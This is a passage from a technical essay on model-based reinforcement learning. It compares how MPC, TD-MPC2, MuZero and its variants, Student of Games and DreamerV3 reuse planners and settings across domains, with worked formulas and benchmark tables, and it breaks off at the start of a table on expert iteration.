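| Sampling time | 10 minutes | Often chosen so that 30 to 120 coefficients cover the full response |
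| Constraints | 0 to 6 kW | Strict limits on inputs, mostly softer ones on outputs |
| State estimator | A thermometer | Usually a correction that adds the latest prediction error to later predictions |
| Solver | Algebra | Least squares, quadratic programming or a nonlinear method |

These settings affect what the controller does even when the model stays the same. If the weight on heater power rises from 1 to 4, the first input for the small tank falls from 4.70 to 3.63 kW. Engineers also decide which outputs to control and which inputs the controller can adjust. The industrial record therefore can't show that the model alone explains why a controller works in one plant and not in another.

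### When the optimiser has to change

With a linear model, linear limits and a quadratic cost like the tank's, the planner solves a quadratic program. The cost is shaped like a bowl, so a solver that keeps moving downhill will reach the best plan. A nonlinear model can give the cost several valleys. If a robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right, a downhill solver may settle on whichever side its first guess was on, even if the other route is much shorter.

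Contact causes a different difficulty. Until a robot's hand touches a cup, small changes to the hand's path do not affect the cup's predicted position. The slope of the cost is then zero, so a solver that relies on slopes has no direction to follow. Once the hand touches the cup, the slope changes abruptly.

The nonlinear products in Qin and Badgwell's survey mostly solved a series of simplified problems, and several used different solvers. Such methods have since improved a great deal, which is why the second edition of the standard textbook *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017) added a chapter on them.

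If engineers change the optimiser along with the model, they have reused the control loop but not the whole search procedure. The second step of the inference from reuse, that the search is the same in both domains, is then false. Engineers can keep the search the same by using an optimiser that only needs to simulate plans and score them. Such an optimiser can work with almost any model, but it has to try many plans, and it may miss the good ones when plans are long or there are many inputs.

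### Planning in a learned model

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) combines a planner of this kind with a model that a neural network learns from experience. An encoder learns to turn an observation into a latent state z, which is a list of numbers. Other networks predict the next latent state, the reward R and the value Q of taking a given action. A policy prior suggests actions.

The training objective penalises errors in predicting the next latent state, the reward and the value. The network doesn't have to reconstruct the observation, so it can ignore details that don't affect these predictions.

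To choose an action, TD-MPC2 uses a method called Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI). The planner samples 512 sequences of three actions each, 24 of them from the policy prior and the rest from a bell curve centred on the previous plan, shifted by one step. It gives each sequence the score

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

The planner then computes a weighted average of the 64 best sequences, centers the bell curve on that average, adjusts the curve's width and samples again. After six rounds, it carries out the first action and starts over.

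The planner predicts only three steps of a task that lasts 500, so a plan's score depends heavily on the terminal value, Q. With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, the three predicted rewards make up only 3 percent of the score, and Q makes up the other 97 percent. The first few actions can still matter more than this suggests, because the planner chooses between candidate plans by the differences in their scores.

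Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks from four collections, training a separate agent for each task. (A later agent, Newt, shares one network among many tasks.) The tasks range from balancing a pole with one motor to controlling a hand with 39 muscle inputs. In every collection, TD-MPC2 did better overall than DreamerV3, the original TD-MPC and the model-free method SAC. On Pick YCB, in which a robot arm must pick up any of 74 objects, it succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, while the other methods failed to learn the task with the same amount of training. On ten tasks with camera images, it only matched the best alternatives.

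All of this used one set of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. The researchers had not run TD-MPC2 on the muscle-control collection before the reported results, so they could not have tuned it to those tasks. A few settings varied, but by fixed rules. The planner ran two extra rounds for tasks with 20 or more action dimensions, and the discount was 0.99 in one collection and 0.95 in the other three, depending on episode length. This is much closer to reusing an unchanged planner than industrial MPC was.

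The original TD-MPC is an especially informative comparison because its planner is nearly the same as TD-MPC2's. TD-MPC needed different settings for hard tasks, and its training sometimes broke down. TD-MPC2 mainly changed the networks and how they learn, including a way of keeping the latent state within bounds. Better learning must therefore account for most of the improvement. But the world model, value function and policy prior all changed together, both between the two versions and from task to task, so we can't tell from the results which mattered most.

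Two limits on reuse remain. TD-MPC2's planner needs continuous actions, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that discrete ones, such as button presses in a video game, would require a different search, perhaps the tree search MuZero uses. The goal is also harder to change than in the tank, where an engineer can replace 20 with another temperature, because TD-MPC2 builds the goal into its learned reward and value. Other systems plan towards an image of the desired result.

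### What researchers have changed since

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness, reliable deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems. Several follow-up projects have focused on the value function and policy instead of the search. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a performance gap between TD-MPC2's full planner and its policy network acting alone, and trains the policy to imitate the planner.

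*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found that methods of this family persistently overestimate values. The planner collects the training data, but the value function is trained on estimates that assume the policy chooses the next action. When the policy prefers actions that the planner rarely took, there is little data to correct values that are too high, and the policy then learns to favor those actions. The paper proposes keeping the policy close to the planner's recorded actions.

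*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds on this remedy. It changes how the value function learns, how the planner uses values at the end of its horizon, and what the policy optimises, but keeps the same world model design and MPPI procedure. Comparing it with its predecessor is therefore a fairly direct test of learned guidance. The test is imperfect because different guidance leads the agent to collect different data, from which the world model also learns.

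## What stayed the same when MuZero moved from Go to Atari?

Unlike TD-MPC2's planner, MuZero can choose between moves on a board or buttons on a joystick, because it uses the tree search of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero planned with the real rules of each game. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), it used them to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of the game.

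MuZero replaces all three with the predictions of a neural network. It still receives a list of the legal moves in the current position. It has no such list deeper in the search, but the network soon learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games. The search can continue past the end of a game because the network learns to keep predicting the same value from there.

The network has three parts:

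| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, h | Recent observations, such as board positions or screen images | Hidden state s₀ |
| Dynamics, g | Hidden state sₖ₋₁ and a possible action aₖ | Predicted reward rₖ and next hidden state sₖ |
| Prediction, f | Hidden state sₖ | Policy pₖ and value vₖ |

A hidden state is a grid of numbers with no fixed meaning. As in TD-MPC2, the network doesn't have to reconstruct the observation from it. Researchers use the term "value-equivalent" for a model like this, which learns only to predict rewards, values and policies. The functions h and g make up the world model, and f guides the search.

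### One simulation of the search

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, the method also used to plan with Gemini's game simulators. Each simulation adds one state to the tree. For every action a in a state s, the tree stores the visit count N, the average value Q and the prior probability P, which comes from the policy output of f.

A simulation starts at the current state and repeatedly selects the action with the highest

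Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a)) × [c₁ + log((ΣN + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

where ΣN is the number of visits to all actions in that state, c₁ is 1.25 and c₂ is 19,652. The part after Q is a bonus for actions that the policy recommends or that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has made 16 visits, so that √ΣN is 4 and the square bracket is 1.251:

| Action | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
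| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | **0.90** |

The search selects C, even though C has the lowest value and prior, because it has tried C only once. It keeps selecting actions this way until it reaches one it has never tried from that state.

The next step is expansion. The dynamics function computes the reward and the new hidden state, the prediction function computes a policy and a value for that state, and the search adds the result to the tree.

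The last stage, backup, updates the averages along the path. If the simulation returns a value of 0.25, the average for C falls from 0.40 to 0.325 and its visit count rises to 2. Its total is then 0.67, so the next simulation selects A.

In Atari, the backup also includes rewards along the way. If the first action on a path earns 2 points, the second earns none, and the network gives the final state a value of 10, then with a discount of 0.997 the value backed up to the first action is 2 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 10 = 11.94. In Go there are no rewards before the end and the discount is 1. The same code also reverses the sign of the value when it is the opponent's turn.

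Atari scores created a further problem. The formula adds Q to a bonus that is usually below 1, which works when values lie between 0 and 1. In a game with scores in the thousands, Q would swamp the bonus. Dividing by each game's highest possible score would fix this, but someone would have to look up that score for every game. MuZero instead rescales Q using the lowest and highest values in the current tree:

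(Q − min) / (max − min)

If the values seen so far range from 2,000 to 2,400, MuZero rescales a value of 2,300 to 0.75. This small addition lets it keep the same selection rule for games with very different scores.

Keeping the constant 19,652 was less of an achievement, because it hardly affects the search. The term in square brackets rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 visits, and it barely changes over 50.

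### How search results become training targets

After the last simulation, MuZero chooses its move according to the visit counts. It also stores the counts as a training target for the policy, because they usually describe a better policy than the one the network suggested. If 800 simulations visited three moves 480, 240 and 80 times, the target is 60, 30 and 10 percent. Training a network to immediately give the answer that a search would have computed is called amortized planning, and it gives the next search a better prior.

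For each training example, MuZero takes a position from a stored game, computes its hidden state with h, and applies g five times, using the five actions that actually followed. At every step it compares its predictions with what the search and the game produced. The loss is

Σ [ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ)] + Σ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + c‖θ‖²

where the first sum runs from k = 0 to 5 and the second from k = 1 to 5. Here π is the share of visits each action received, z is the value target, u is the real reward, and the last term discourages large network weights θ.

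In Go, z is the final result of the game. Atari games can last half an hour, so there MuZero adds up the next ten rewards and then uses the value that its own search computed ten steps later:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν

With γ = 0.997, the search value ν has a weight of 0.97. So search results train both the policy and the value function in Atari, but directly train only the policy in Go.

MuZero trains its world model, policy prior and value function together with one loss. When the researchers replaced a Go network with a Ms. Pac-Man network, they therefore replaced all three. As with TD-MPC2, the world model was not the only thing that changed between domains.

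### What was fixed and what changed

DeepMind also published pseudocode with a separate configuration for each board game and one for Atari, and there is a copy in *MuZero pseudocode*, posted by ipsec. Together with the paper, it gives the following comparison:

| | Setting | Go | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Selection rule and constants | 1.25 and 19,652 | 1.25 and 19,652 |
| Fixed | Steps predicted in training | 5 | 5 |
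| Fixed | Length of training | 1 million steps | 1 million steps |
| Fixed | Broad network design | 16 blocks of convolutional layers | The same, plus layers that shrink the image |
| Changed | Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Changed | Discount | 1 | 0.997 |
| Changed | Value target | Final result | Ten rewards plus a later search value |
| Changed | Value loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy over 601 categories |
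| Changed | Reward loss | None | Cross-entropy over 601 categories |
| Changed | Sampling of stored positions | All equally likely | More often those with large value errors |
| Changed | Input | Last 8 board positions | Last 32 screen images and 32 actions |
| Changed | Encoding of an action | A 19 × 19 grid that marks one point | One of 18 joystick actions, copied across a 6 × 6 grid |
| Changed | Range of values in the search | −1 to 1, known in advance | Lowest and highest values in the tree |
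| Changed | Network weights | Trained on Go | Trained separately for each game |

Some of these changes follow from the games. Go has no rewards before the end, so there is no reward loss. The researchers made other changes for speed or stability. They cut the simulations to 50 because Atari offers far fewer actions than Go, and found that the exact number mattered little. They switched to cross-entropy because squared error was less stable when rewards and values varied in size. The network compresses large values, then splits each one between the nearest whole numbers, so a compressed value of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4.

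Even the board games did not share every setting. The pseudocode uses a different level of exploration noise for each of Go, chess and shogi, and a lower learning rate for Go than for the other two. The chess network also receives the last 100 positions instead of 8, so that it can predict draws correctly.

Google DeepMind (2020) published a chart of its progress from AlphaGo to MuZero, in which the number of games grows while the human data, domain knowledge and rules that people supply shrink to nothing. The chart describes the search fairly, because the search uses the rules only at the current position. But people still used domain knowledge, such as the fact that chess draws depend on a long history, and they also designed the encoding of the moves.

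The 57 Atari games test reuse better than the move from Go to Atari does, because a single configuration covers all of them. The researchers trained a new network for each game and changed nothing else in the algorithm.

### The scores

Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also used a smaller network, which needed less computation for each position in the search tree.

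For Atari, the researchers compared each score with those of a human tester and of random play:

(MuZero − random) / (human − random)

In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scored 307, the human player 6,952 and MuZero 243,401. On a scale where random play is 0 percent and the human score is 100 percent, MuZero scored 3,659 percent. Its median over the 57 games was 2,041 percent. The best earlier agent, a model-free method called R2D2, had a median of 1,921 percent after training on almost twice as many frames. MuZero scored higher than R2D2 in 42 of the games.

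A median can't show how badly the worst games went, though. MuZero scored below the human tester in six of them:

| Game | Random play | Human | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0.4 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 3,787 | 57 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −30,022 | −29,968 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 5,323 | 15,300 |

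MuZero used the same algorithm and settings in Venture and Montezuma's Revenge as in Ms. Pac-Man. Learning methods of the time could score in both games without a world model, as R2D2 did. Poor exploration is a likely cause of MuZero's low scores in some of these games, because an agent that never finds a reward has no examples from which to learn where the reward is.

The starting position had some effect on MuZero's scores. When games began from positions that human experts had reached, MuZero scored slightly above random play in Solaris rather than far below it, but it fell below random play in Pitfall. Its scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture stayed close to random.

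MuZero's scores also varied between training runs on the same game. The supplement to the 2020 journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, gives the scores from ten training runs in each of five games. In Ms. Pac-Man the standard deviation was 7 percent of the mean. In Q*bert it was 81 percent, with a mean of 237,394 and a standard deviation of 193,266. The Q*bert score in the main results table, 72,276, was therefore rather unlucky.

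These repeated runs hold more fixed than any comparison between games, because the game, the search and the settings all stayed the same. The differences must come from what each network happened to experience and learn. That counts against the search as the explanation, but it doesn't single out the world model, since the policy and value function also differed from run to run.

### Where the search itself had to change

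MuZero used the same algorithm for all 57 Atari games. From Go to Atari, the selection rule and the training loop stayed the same, but the training targets, the losses and the inputs changed. In all of these domains, the planner can list every action, each action has a nearly predictable result, and no opponent holds secret information. When researchers dropped any of these conditions, they had to change the search.

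When MuZero adds a state to its tree, it creates a branch for every possible action, which is impractical when actions are continuous. A simulated humanoid with 21 joint controls would have more than 10 billion actions even if each control had only three settings. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions from the policy and searches only those.

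This requires a correction to the selection formula. An action with a high prior is more likely to be in the sample, so if the formula also gave it a larger bonus, the prior would count twice. Sampled MuZero replaces P with a value proportional to

(β̂ / β) × P

where β is the probability of drawing the action and β̂ is its actual share of the sample. If the planner draws 20 different actions directly from the policy, β equals P and each action gets a prior of 1/20. The rest of the search stays the same.

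The new search also works where the old one did. In Go, sampling 50 of the 362 possible moves worked nearly as well as the full search. In Ms. Pac-Man, sampling 3 of the 18 actions was enough, but sampling 2 was not. Sampled MuZero learned to control the 21-dimensional humanoid from camera images, so one tree search can handle both board games and the kind of robot control for which TD-MPC2 uses a different planner.

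Its reach still varied with the conditions. On a benchmark that adds complications such as delays and noise, its score with the humanoid fell from 289 at the easy level to 109 at the medium level and 1.2 at the hard level, where three other methods did equally badly.

MuZero's dynamics function predicts one next state for each action, which can mislead the search when the result depends on chance. Suppose a robot can stay at its desk and earn 6, or walk to a lift that works half the time. A light at the lift shows green if it is working, in which case the robot takes it and earns 10, and red if it isn't, in which case the robot earns nothing. Walking to the lift is worth 5 on average, so the robot should stay. But the robot has only taken the lift when the light was green, so in its data, walking and then taking the lift always earned 10. A model that receives only the actions learns to predict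 10 for that sequence, so the search wrongly prefers it to staying.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this bias and finds that MuZero did surprisingly well in some random environments. One reason is that the search averages its estimates. In the example, the network's value for walking to the lift is correctly 5, and only its estimate for the next step is wrong. The average is 5 after one visit. If every later visit continues with "take the lift", it rises to 7.5 after two visits and 9.5 after ten. A short search can therefore make the right choice where a longer one goes wrong.

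Stochastic MuZero avoids the problem by dividing each transition into two parts, as Schrittwieser (2022) explains in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*. The action leads to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a move but before the opponent rolls the dice, and a chance outcome then leads to the next state. The search tree has a separate kind of node for each part. The search uses the old formula at nodes where the player decides, and Mononofu (2022), in *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*, still lists the constants 1.25 and 19,652. At chance nodes, the search samples an outcome from the probabilities that the model predicts. Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, had already searched over actions and chance outcomes in a similar way.

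The model has 32 codes available for chance outcomes and learns from later observations how to use them, without being given a list of the possible outcomes. In backgammon it learned to use 21, the number of different rolls of two dice, and in Go it used one.

Stochastic MuZero matched MuZero at Go and did much better at 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. It also played backgammon better than the program GNUbg at its Grandmaster setting. Schrittwieser says it beat earlier 2048 agents that had the real simulator, while *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) gives its average score as about 510,000 points and calls that comparable to other learning methods.

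The improvement over MuZero came from a more expressive world model, but the planner had to change too, because the old search could not have used that model. The old search had only one kind of node, so it could not distinguish an outcome that the player chooses from one that the dice determine.

A planner can't treat an opponent's hidden cards as just another chance event, because they affect how the opponent plays. Each bet therefore reveals something about the cards, and a good player also has to avoid revealing too much. *SkyNet* (2026) notes that neither MuZero nor its main extensions deal with hidden information. For Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, the Stochastic MuZero pseudocode adds a second network that learns the player's average policy, and the program sometimes acts on that policy instead of searching.

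Rock, paper, scissors shows why the usual search is unsuitable. No single move is best, and an opponent can beat any player who always makes the same one. The safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time, but a search for the best action isn't designed to find such a mixture.

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a search based on regret, which is how much better another action would have done. A player who loses with rock against paper scores −1. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The player next chooses in proportion to these regrets, playing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over many such rounds approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

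The states in the tree also differ, each combining what both players can see with probabilities for what each player might be holding. Student of Games still uses AlphaZero's selection rule to choose which branches to explore, but mixes it half and half with the regret-based strategy. Unlike MuZero, it uses the real rules of each game.

Student of Games beat Slumbot, the best openly available program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It also won 55 percent of its games against the strongest existing program for Scotland Yard, in which detectives hunt a player whose position they rarely see. Some settings still depended on the game. In poker, the researchers reduced about 20,000 possible actions to 4 or 5. In games with hidden information, the algorithm adds all the actions from a state to its search tree at once, while in chess and Go it adds only one.

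This kind of search needs more than MuZero's existing world model. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) first sets out what a learned model must represent when players have private information. Its method covers two-player games without chance events, and in small games it found strategies that were harder to exploit than those of a model-free method trained alongside it.

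Student of Games comes closer than MuZero to using one search for every kind of game, but this generality made it weaker at Go. With 16,000 simulations per move, it won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero with 8,000, although the two had used similar amounts of computing power in training. Both had a perfect model of Go, so the world model can't explain the gap. Schmid and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's search is more efficient when nothing is hidden. The two programs also trained different networks to guide their searches, which may explain some of the gap.

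## Does DreamerV3 show the same thing, given that it does not search when it acts?

DreamerV3 chooses each action by sampling from a policy network, without looking ahead, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Its planning happens in the background, during training, when the world model generates short sequences of states and rewards, called imagined trajectories, for the policy to learn from. DreamerV3 therefore reuses a training procedure across domains, whereas MuZero reuses a search.

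While the agent acts, the world model still computes the state that the policy receives as input, but nothing in the agent compares the outcomes of different actions. In the shop example, the planner would use a corrected sale price in its next decision. If someone corrected the reward predictions of a trained DreamerV3 agent, its policy would keep choosing the same actions until further training changed it.

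### The world model, the critic and the actor

A single image from Minecraft doesn't show what is behind the player, so DreamerV3's world model is recurrent. It keeps a memory h, which it updates at every step, and compresses each new observation into a code z. The state consists of h and z.

| Part of the world model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Previous memory, code and action | New memory h |
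| Encoder | Memory h and the real observation | Code z |
| Dynamics predictor | Memory h only | A guess at the code z |
| Reward and continuation predictors | h and z | Reward, and whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | h and z | A reconstruction of the observation |

The dynamics predictor makes imagined trajectories possible. Each one starts from a stored moment of real experience. The policy picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor supplies the code that the encoder would otherwise compute from a real image. This repeats for about 16 steps.

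In Minecraft, which runs at 20 steps per second, 16 steps cover 0.8 seconds, while an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The critic, DreamerV3's value function, has to account for everything after the trajectory ends. It learns from a return R that mixes its own estimates with the predicted rewards:

R = r + γc[(1 − λ)v′ + λR′]

Here r is the predicted reward, c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, v′ is the critic's value for the next state, and R′ is the return computed from the next state onwards. At the last step, R is the critic's value. The discount γ is 0.997 and λ is 0.95. For example, if r = 1, c = 1, v′ = 10 and R′ = 12, then R = 1 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 12) = 12.86.

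If the reward is constant, the first 16 rewards make up less than 5 percent of the total discounted value, so DreamerV3 relies on its value function about as much as TD-MPC2 does.

The actor is the policy network. Training makes an imagined action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to a lower one. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying different actions. All three networks learn together while the agent collects new experience, so a better policy also gives the world model data from new places.

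### How one configuration copes with different domains

Rewards and observations differ enormously in size between domains. The highest possible scores in Atari range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 compresses large values to keep training stable, in its case with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 1,000 into 6.91 and −1,000 into −6.91, but it hardly changes 0.1, which becomes 0.095. The two Atari scores become 2.4 and 18.3. DreamerV3 applies symlog to observations that are numbers rather than images. For rewards and returns, it uses a related method in which the network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values spaced increasingly far apart. As in MuZero, training splits each target between the two nearest values, so the size of the target does not directly affect the size of the training update.

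Return normalisation does a similar job for the actor. The bonus for randomness has a fixed weight, so without normalisation it would be negligible in a game with returns in the thousands. DreamerV3 measures the range S between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns and divides by S if it is greater than 1. If most returns lie between 200 and 2,200, S is 2,000, and an action that did 100 points better than expected counts as 0.05. If returns range only from 0 to 0.1, DreamerV3 does not rescale them, because dividing by 0.1 would make random errors ten times larger.

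The world model needs a balance of a different kind. Its loss is

L = L_pred + max(1, D_dyn) + 0.1 × max(1, D_rep)

L_pred measures errors in the reconstruction, the reward and the continuation signal. Both D terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the gap between the encoder's code and the dynamics predictor's guess. D_dyn trains the predictor to match the encoder. D_rep, which has a tenth of D_dyn's weight, trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict.

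If D_rep had too much weight, the encoder could discard anything unpredictable, including a ball a few pixels wide that decides the game. With too little, the encoder could fill the code with scenery details that don't affect the task. Earlier world models needed different weights for simple and complex graphics. DreamerV3 combines a small weight with "free bits". Once the divergence falls below 1, the max function makes the term constant, so it stops affecting training.

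Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on 14 varied tasks. Balancing the divergence terms, together with free bits, mattered most, followed by return normalisation and the method for predicting rewards and returns. Each technique was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others.

These techniques complicate the claim that the world model sets the agent's reach. They contain no knowledge of any particular game, so they can't explain why an agent trained on Pong plays Pong and not chess. But they affect whether the agent learns a game at all, and they don't all work through the world model. The balancing does, but return normalisation acts on the actor, and the reward and return predictions belong partly to the model and partly to the critic. An agent might therefore fail in a new domain because its actor learned badly from a good model.

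In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), Sullivan, Huang and colleagues tested DreamerV3's techniques without a world model by adding the applicable ones to PPO, a widely used model-free method. They used 57 Atari games and 35 robot control tasks. Programmers usually clip Atari rewards to at most 1 point per step, and with clipping the techniques made little difference. The techniques recovered most of the performance that PPO lost when rewards were not clipped. On the control tasks, where rewards were already well scaled, they made PPO somewhat worse.

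So the techniques can handle large differences in reward without a world model, but they did not generally improve PPO. The most important one in DreamerV3, balancing the divergence terms, has no counterpart in PPO because PPO has no dynamics predictor to balance against an encoder.

### More than 150 tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 in eight domains and trained new networks for each task. They name a single world model for many domains as a goal for future work.

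| Domain | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 | Better than MuZero, with a fraction of the computation |
| Atari, 400,000 frames | 26 | Better than all methods compared except EfficientZero, which uses tree search |
| ProcGen, games with randomised levels | 16 | Better than the specialised methods PPG and Rainbow |
| DMLab, three-dimensional mazes and puzzles | 30 | Better than IMPALA and R2D2+, which had ten times as much data |
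| Robot control from body measurements | 20 | About equal to TD-MPC2 |
| Robot control from images | 20 | Better than TD-MPC2 |
| BSuite, tests of specific abilities | 23 | Better than all earlier methods compared |
| Minecraft | 1 | First to find diamonds without human data or a curriculum |

The robot control results differ from those of Hansen and colleagues, who found in 2023 that TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3. DreamerV3's algorithm received several improvements in April 2024, after that comparison.

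The fixed configuration covers the learning rate, the loss weights, the discount and nearly everything else, but not how much the agent trains on each piece of experience. The researchers chose this "replay ratio" to suit each benchmark's data budget. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023 preprint) lists ratios from 32 for Minecraft and the larger Atari benchmark to 1,024 for BSuite, and network sizes of 12 million parameters for robot control and 200 million elsewhere. These changes are much smaller than those MuZero needed between Go and Atari, and they mostly adjust how much computation the agent uses to learn from a given amount of data.

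DreamerV3's scores varied widely between games even though its settings stayed the same. In the preprint's Atari results, it scored 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored 0, and 26,432 in Private Eye, where MuZero scored 100 with the same amount of data. But MuZero scored more than twice as much as DreamerV3 in Ms. Pac-Man, and both scored 0 in Pitfall. In Skiing, DreamerV3 scored −29,965, far below random play.

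In Minecraft, the agent had to obtain 12 items in sequence, from a log to a diamond, and received one point for each. An episode lasted up to 30 minutes in a newly generated world. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but the preprint reports that they found one in only 0.4 percent of episodes at the end of training.

The researchers also made the task easier by speeding up block breaking so that it took only a few steps, as earlier work had done. Breaking a block normally means holding down a button for hundreds of steps. An untrained policy that picks at random from 25 actions has less than a 1 in 10⁵⁵⁹ chance of choosing the right one 400 times in a row. The other algorithms they ran had the same advantage and found no diamonds.

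Without this change, the agent would probably never have broken a block. People also made crafting an item a single action and chose the rewards for intermediate steps. These choices contributed to the agent's reach by determining what experience it could collect.

### Learning from what the world looks like

MuZero's world model learns only from rewards, values and policies, while DreamerV3's also learns from reconstructing observations. To compare these signals, Hafner and colleagues stopped reward and value prediction errors from shaping the network's representations in one version of DreamerV3, and stopped reconstruction errors from doing so in another. Performance fell much more without the reconstruction signal, so DreamerV3 depends mainly on an objective unrelated to the task.

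This is evidence that the way a world model learns can matter a great deal, even when the rest of the algorithm stays the same. But the world model generates the imagined trajectories and also computes the state that the actor and critic receive. Worse representations harm both, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the agent mainly lost the ability to predict or the ability to perceive.

The agent also does not need to reconstruct every pixel. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) removed the decoder and instead trained the state to match the encoder's summary of the image, with a penalty for features that duplicate one another. The rest of the world model, the actor and the critic stayed the same. This version was competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 control tasks and 50 robot manipulation tasks, and trained 1.59 times as fast as the paper's own copy of DreamerV3. Removing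 the decoder without replacing it lowered performance.

R2-Dreamer did much better than DreamerV3 on five tasks with very small objects, such as a target a third of its normal size. Reconstruction errors come mostly from large areas of background, so a model trained to reconstruct images can do well while missing a tiny target. Changing only the world model's training objective extended the agent's reach, although again the change could have worked through either prediction or perception.

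### Applications outside the original benchmarks

Other researchers have had mixed success in using DreamerV3 without tuning. In *Dream to Fly*, Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025) kept the published settings and trained simulated drones to race around three tracks using only camera images. The model-free methods PPO and SAC learned no useful flying in 20 million steps. But the researchers did adjust the reward during training, starting without a penalty for fast rotation and increasing it after the drone had learned to earn rewards. Training took up to 240 hours. One policy then flew a real drone, but its images still came from a simulator.

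In *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tuned the network size and training ratio (also called the replay ratio) for controlling traffic lights along a simulated road. They used two scenarios, the first with most traffic in a single direction and the second with equal flows. The small network worked with a range of ratios, while in the first scenario the large one worked well only at 128. The small network with a ratio of 128 then reduced congestion in both scenarios, though the reward differed slightly because the first scenario ignored queues in the quieter direction.

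The study found no evidence that a higher training ratio made learning converge faster, whereas Hafner and colleagues had found that it reduced the experience needed. Li, Zeng and Yu followed up on a wider road network in *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025). They kept the small neural network and again compared several training ratios.

Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, trained drones to avoid obstacles using depth images. They tested different network sizes and sequence lengths in four sets of training environments, and nearly the same settings were best in all four. The world models predicted well enough to replace the sensors for short periods. On one real flight of 24.7 metres, the drone spent 66 percent of the time acting on predicted readings, in stretches of five seconds.

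They also compared drones trained in different environments. A policy trained with one fixed arrangement of obstacles reached its goal in 99.5 percent of simulated flights with that arrangement, but in only 54.5 percent when ten obstacles were placed randomly. In a real L-shaped corridor with unfamiliar obstacles, it failed all three trials, while a policy trained on five arrangements succeeded in all three.

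These two policies had the same network settings, training algorithm and reward, so the difference in the corridor most likely came from the training environments. But each policy learned together with its own world model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a narrow model from that of a narrow policy.

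## How much of the skill comes from searching at the moment of action?

DreamerV3 acts without searching. MuZero searches before it acts, but it also trains its policy to predict the result of each search. Researchers can therefore measure how much of a trained MuZero agent's skill is left when the policy chooses actions without search.

### How a policy absorbs a search

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber named this kind of training "expert iteration" in 2017. The search is the expert and the policy network is the apprentice, and each improvement in the network also improves the search.

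Suppose the policy gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. A search of 50 simulations visits B most often, because the positions that follow it have higher values. As in MuZero, the shares of visits become the target π, and training reduces the loss

−Σ π(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the policy's probability for move a. The network computes one score per move, and an exponential function followed by rescaling turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a score is p(a) − π(a), so a gradient step of size 1 changes the score by π(a) − p(a):

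| Move | Policy before | Visits | Target | Change in score | Policy after |
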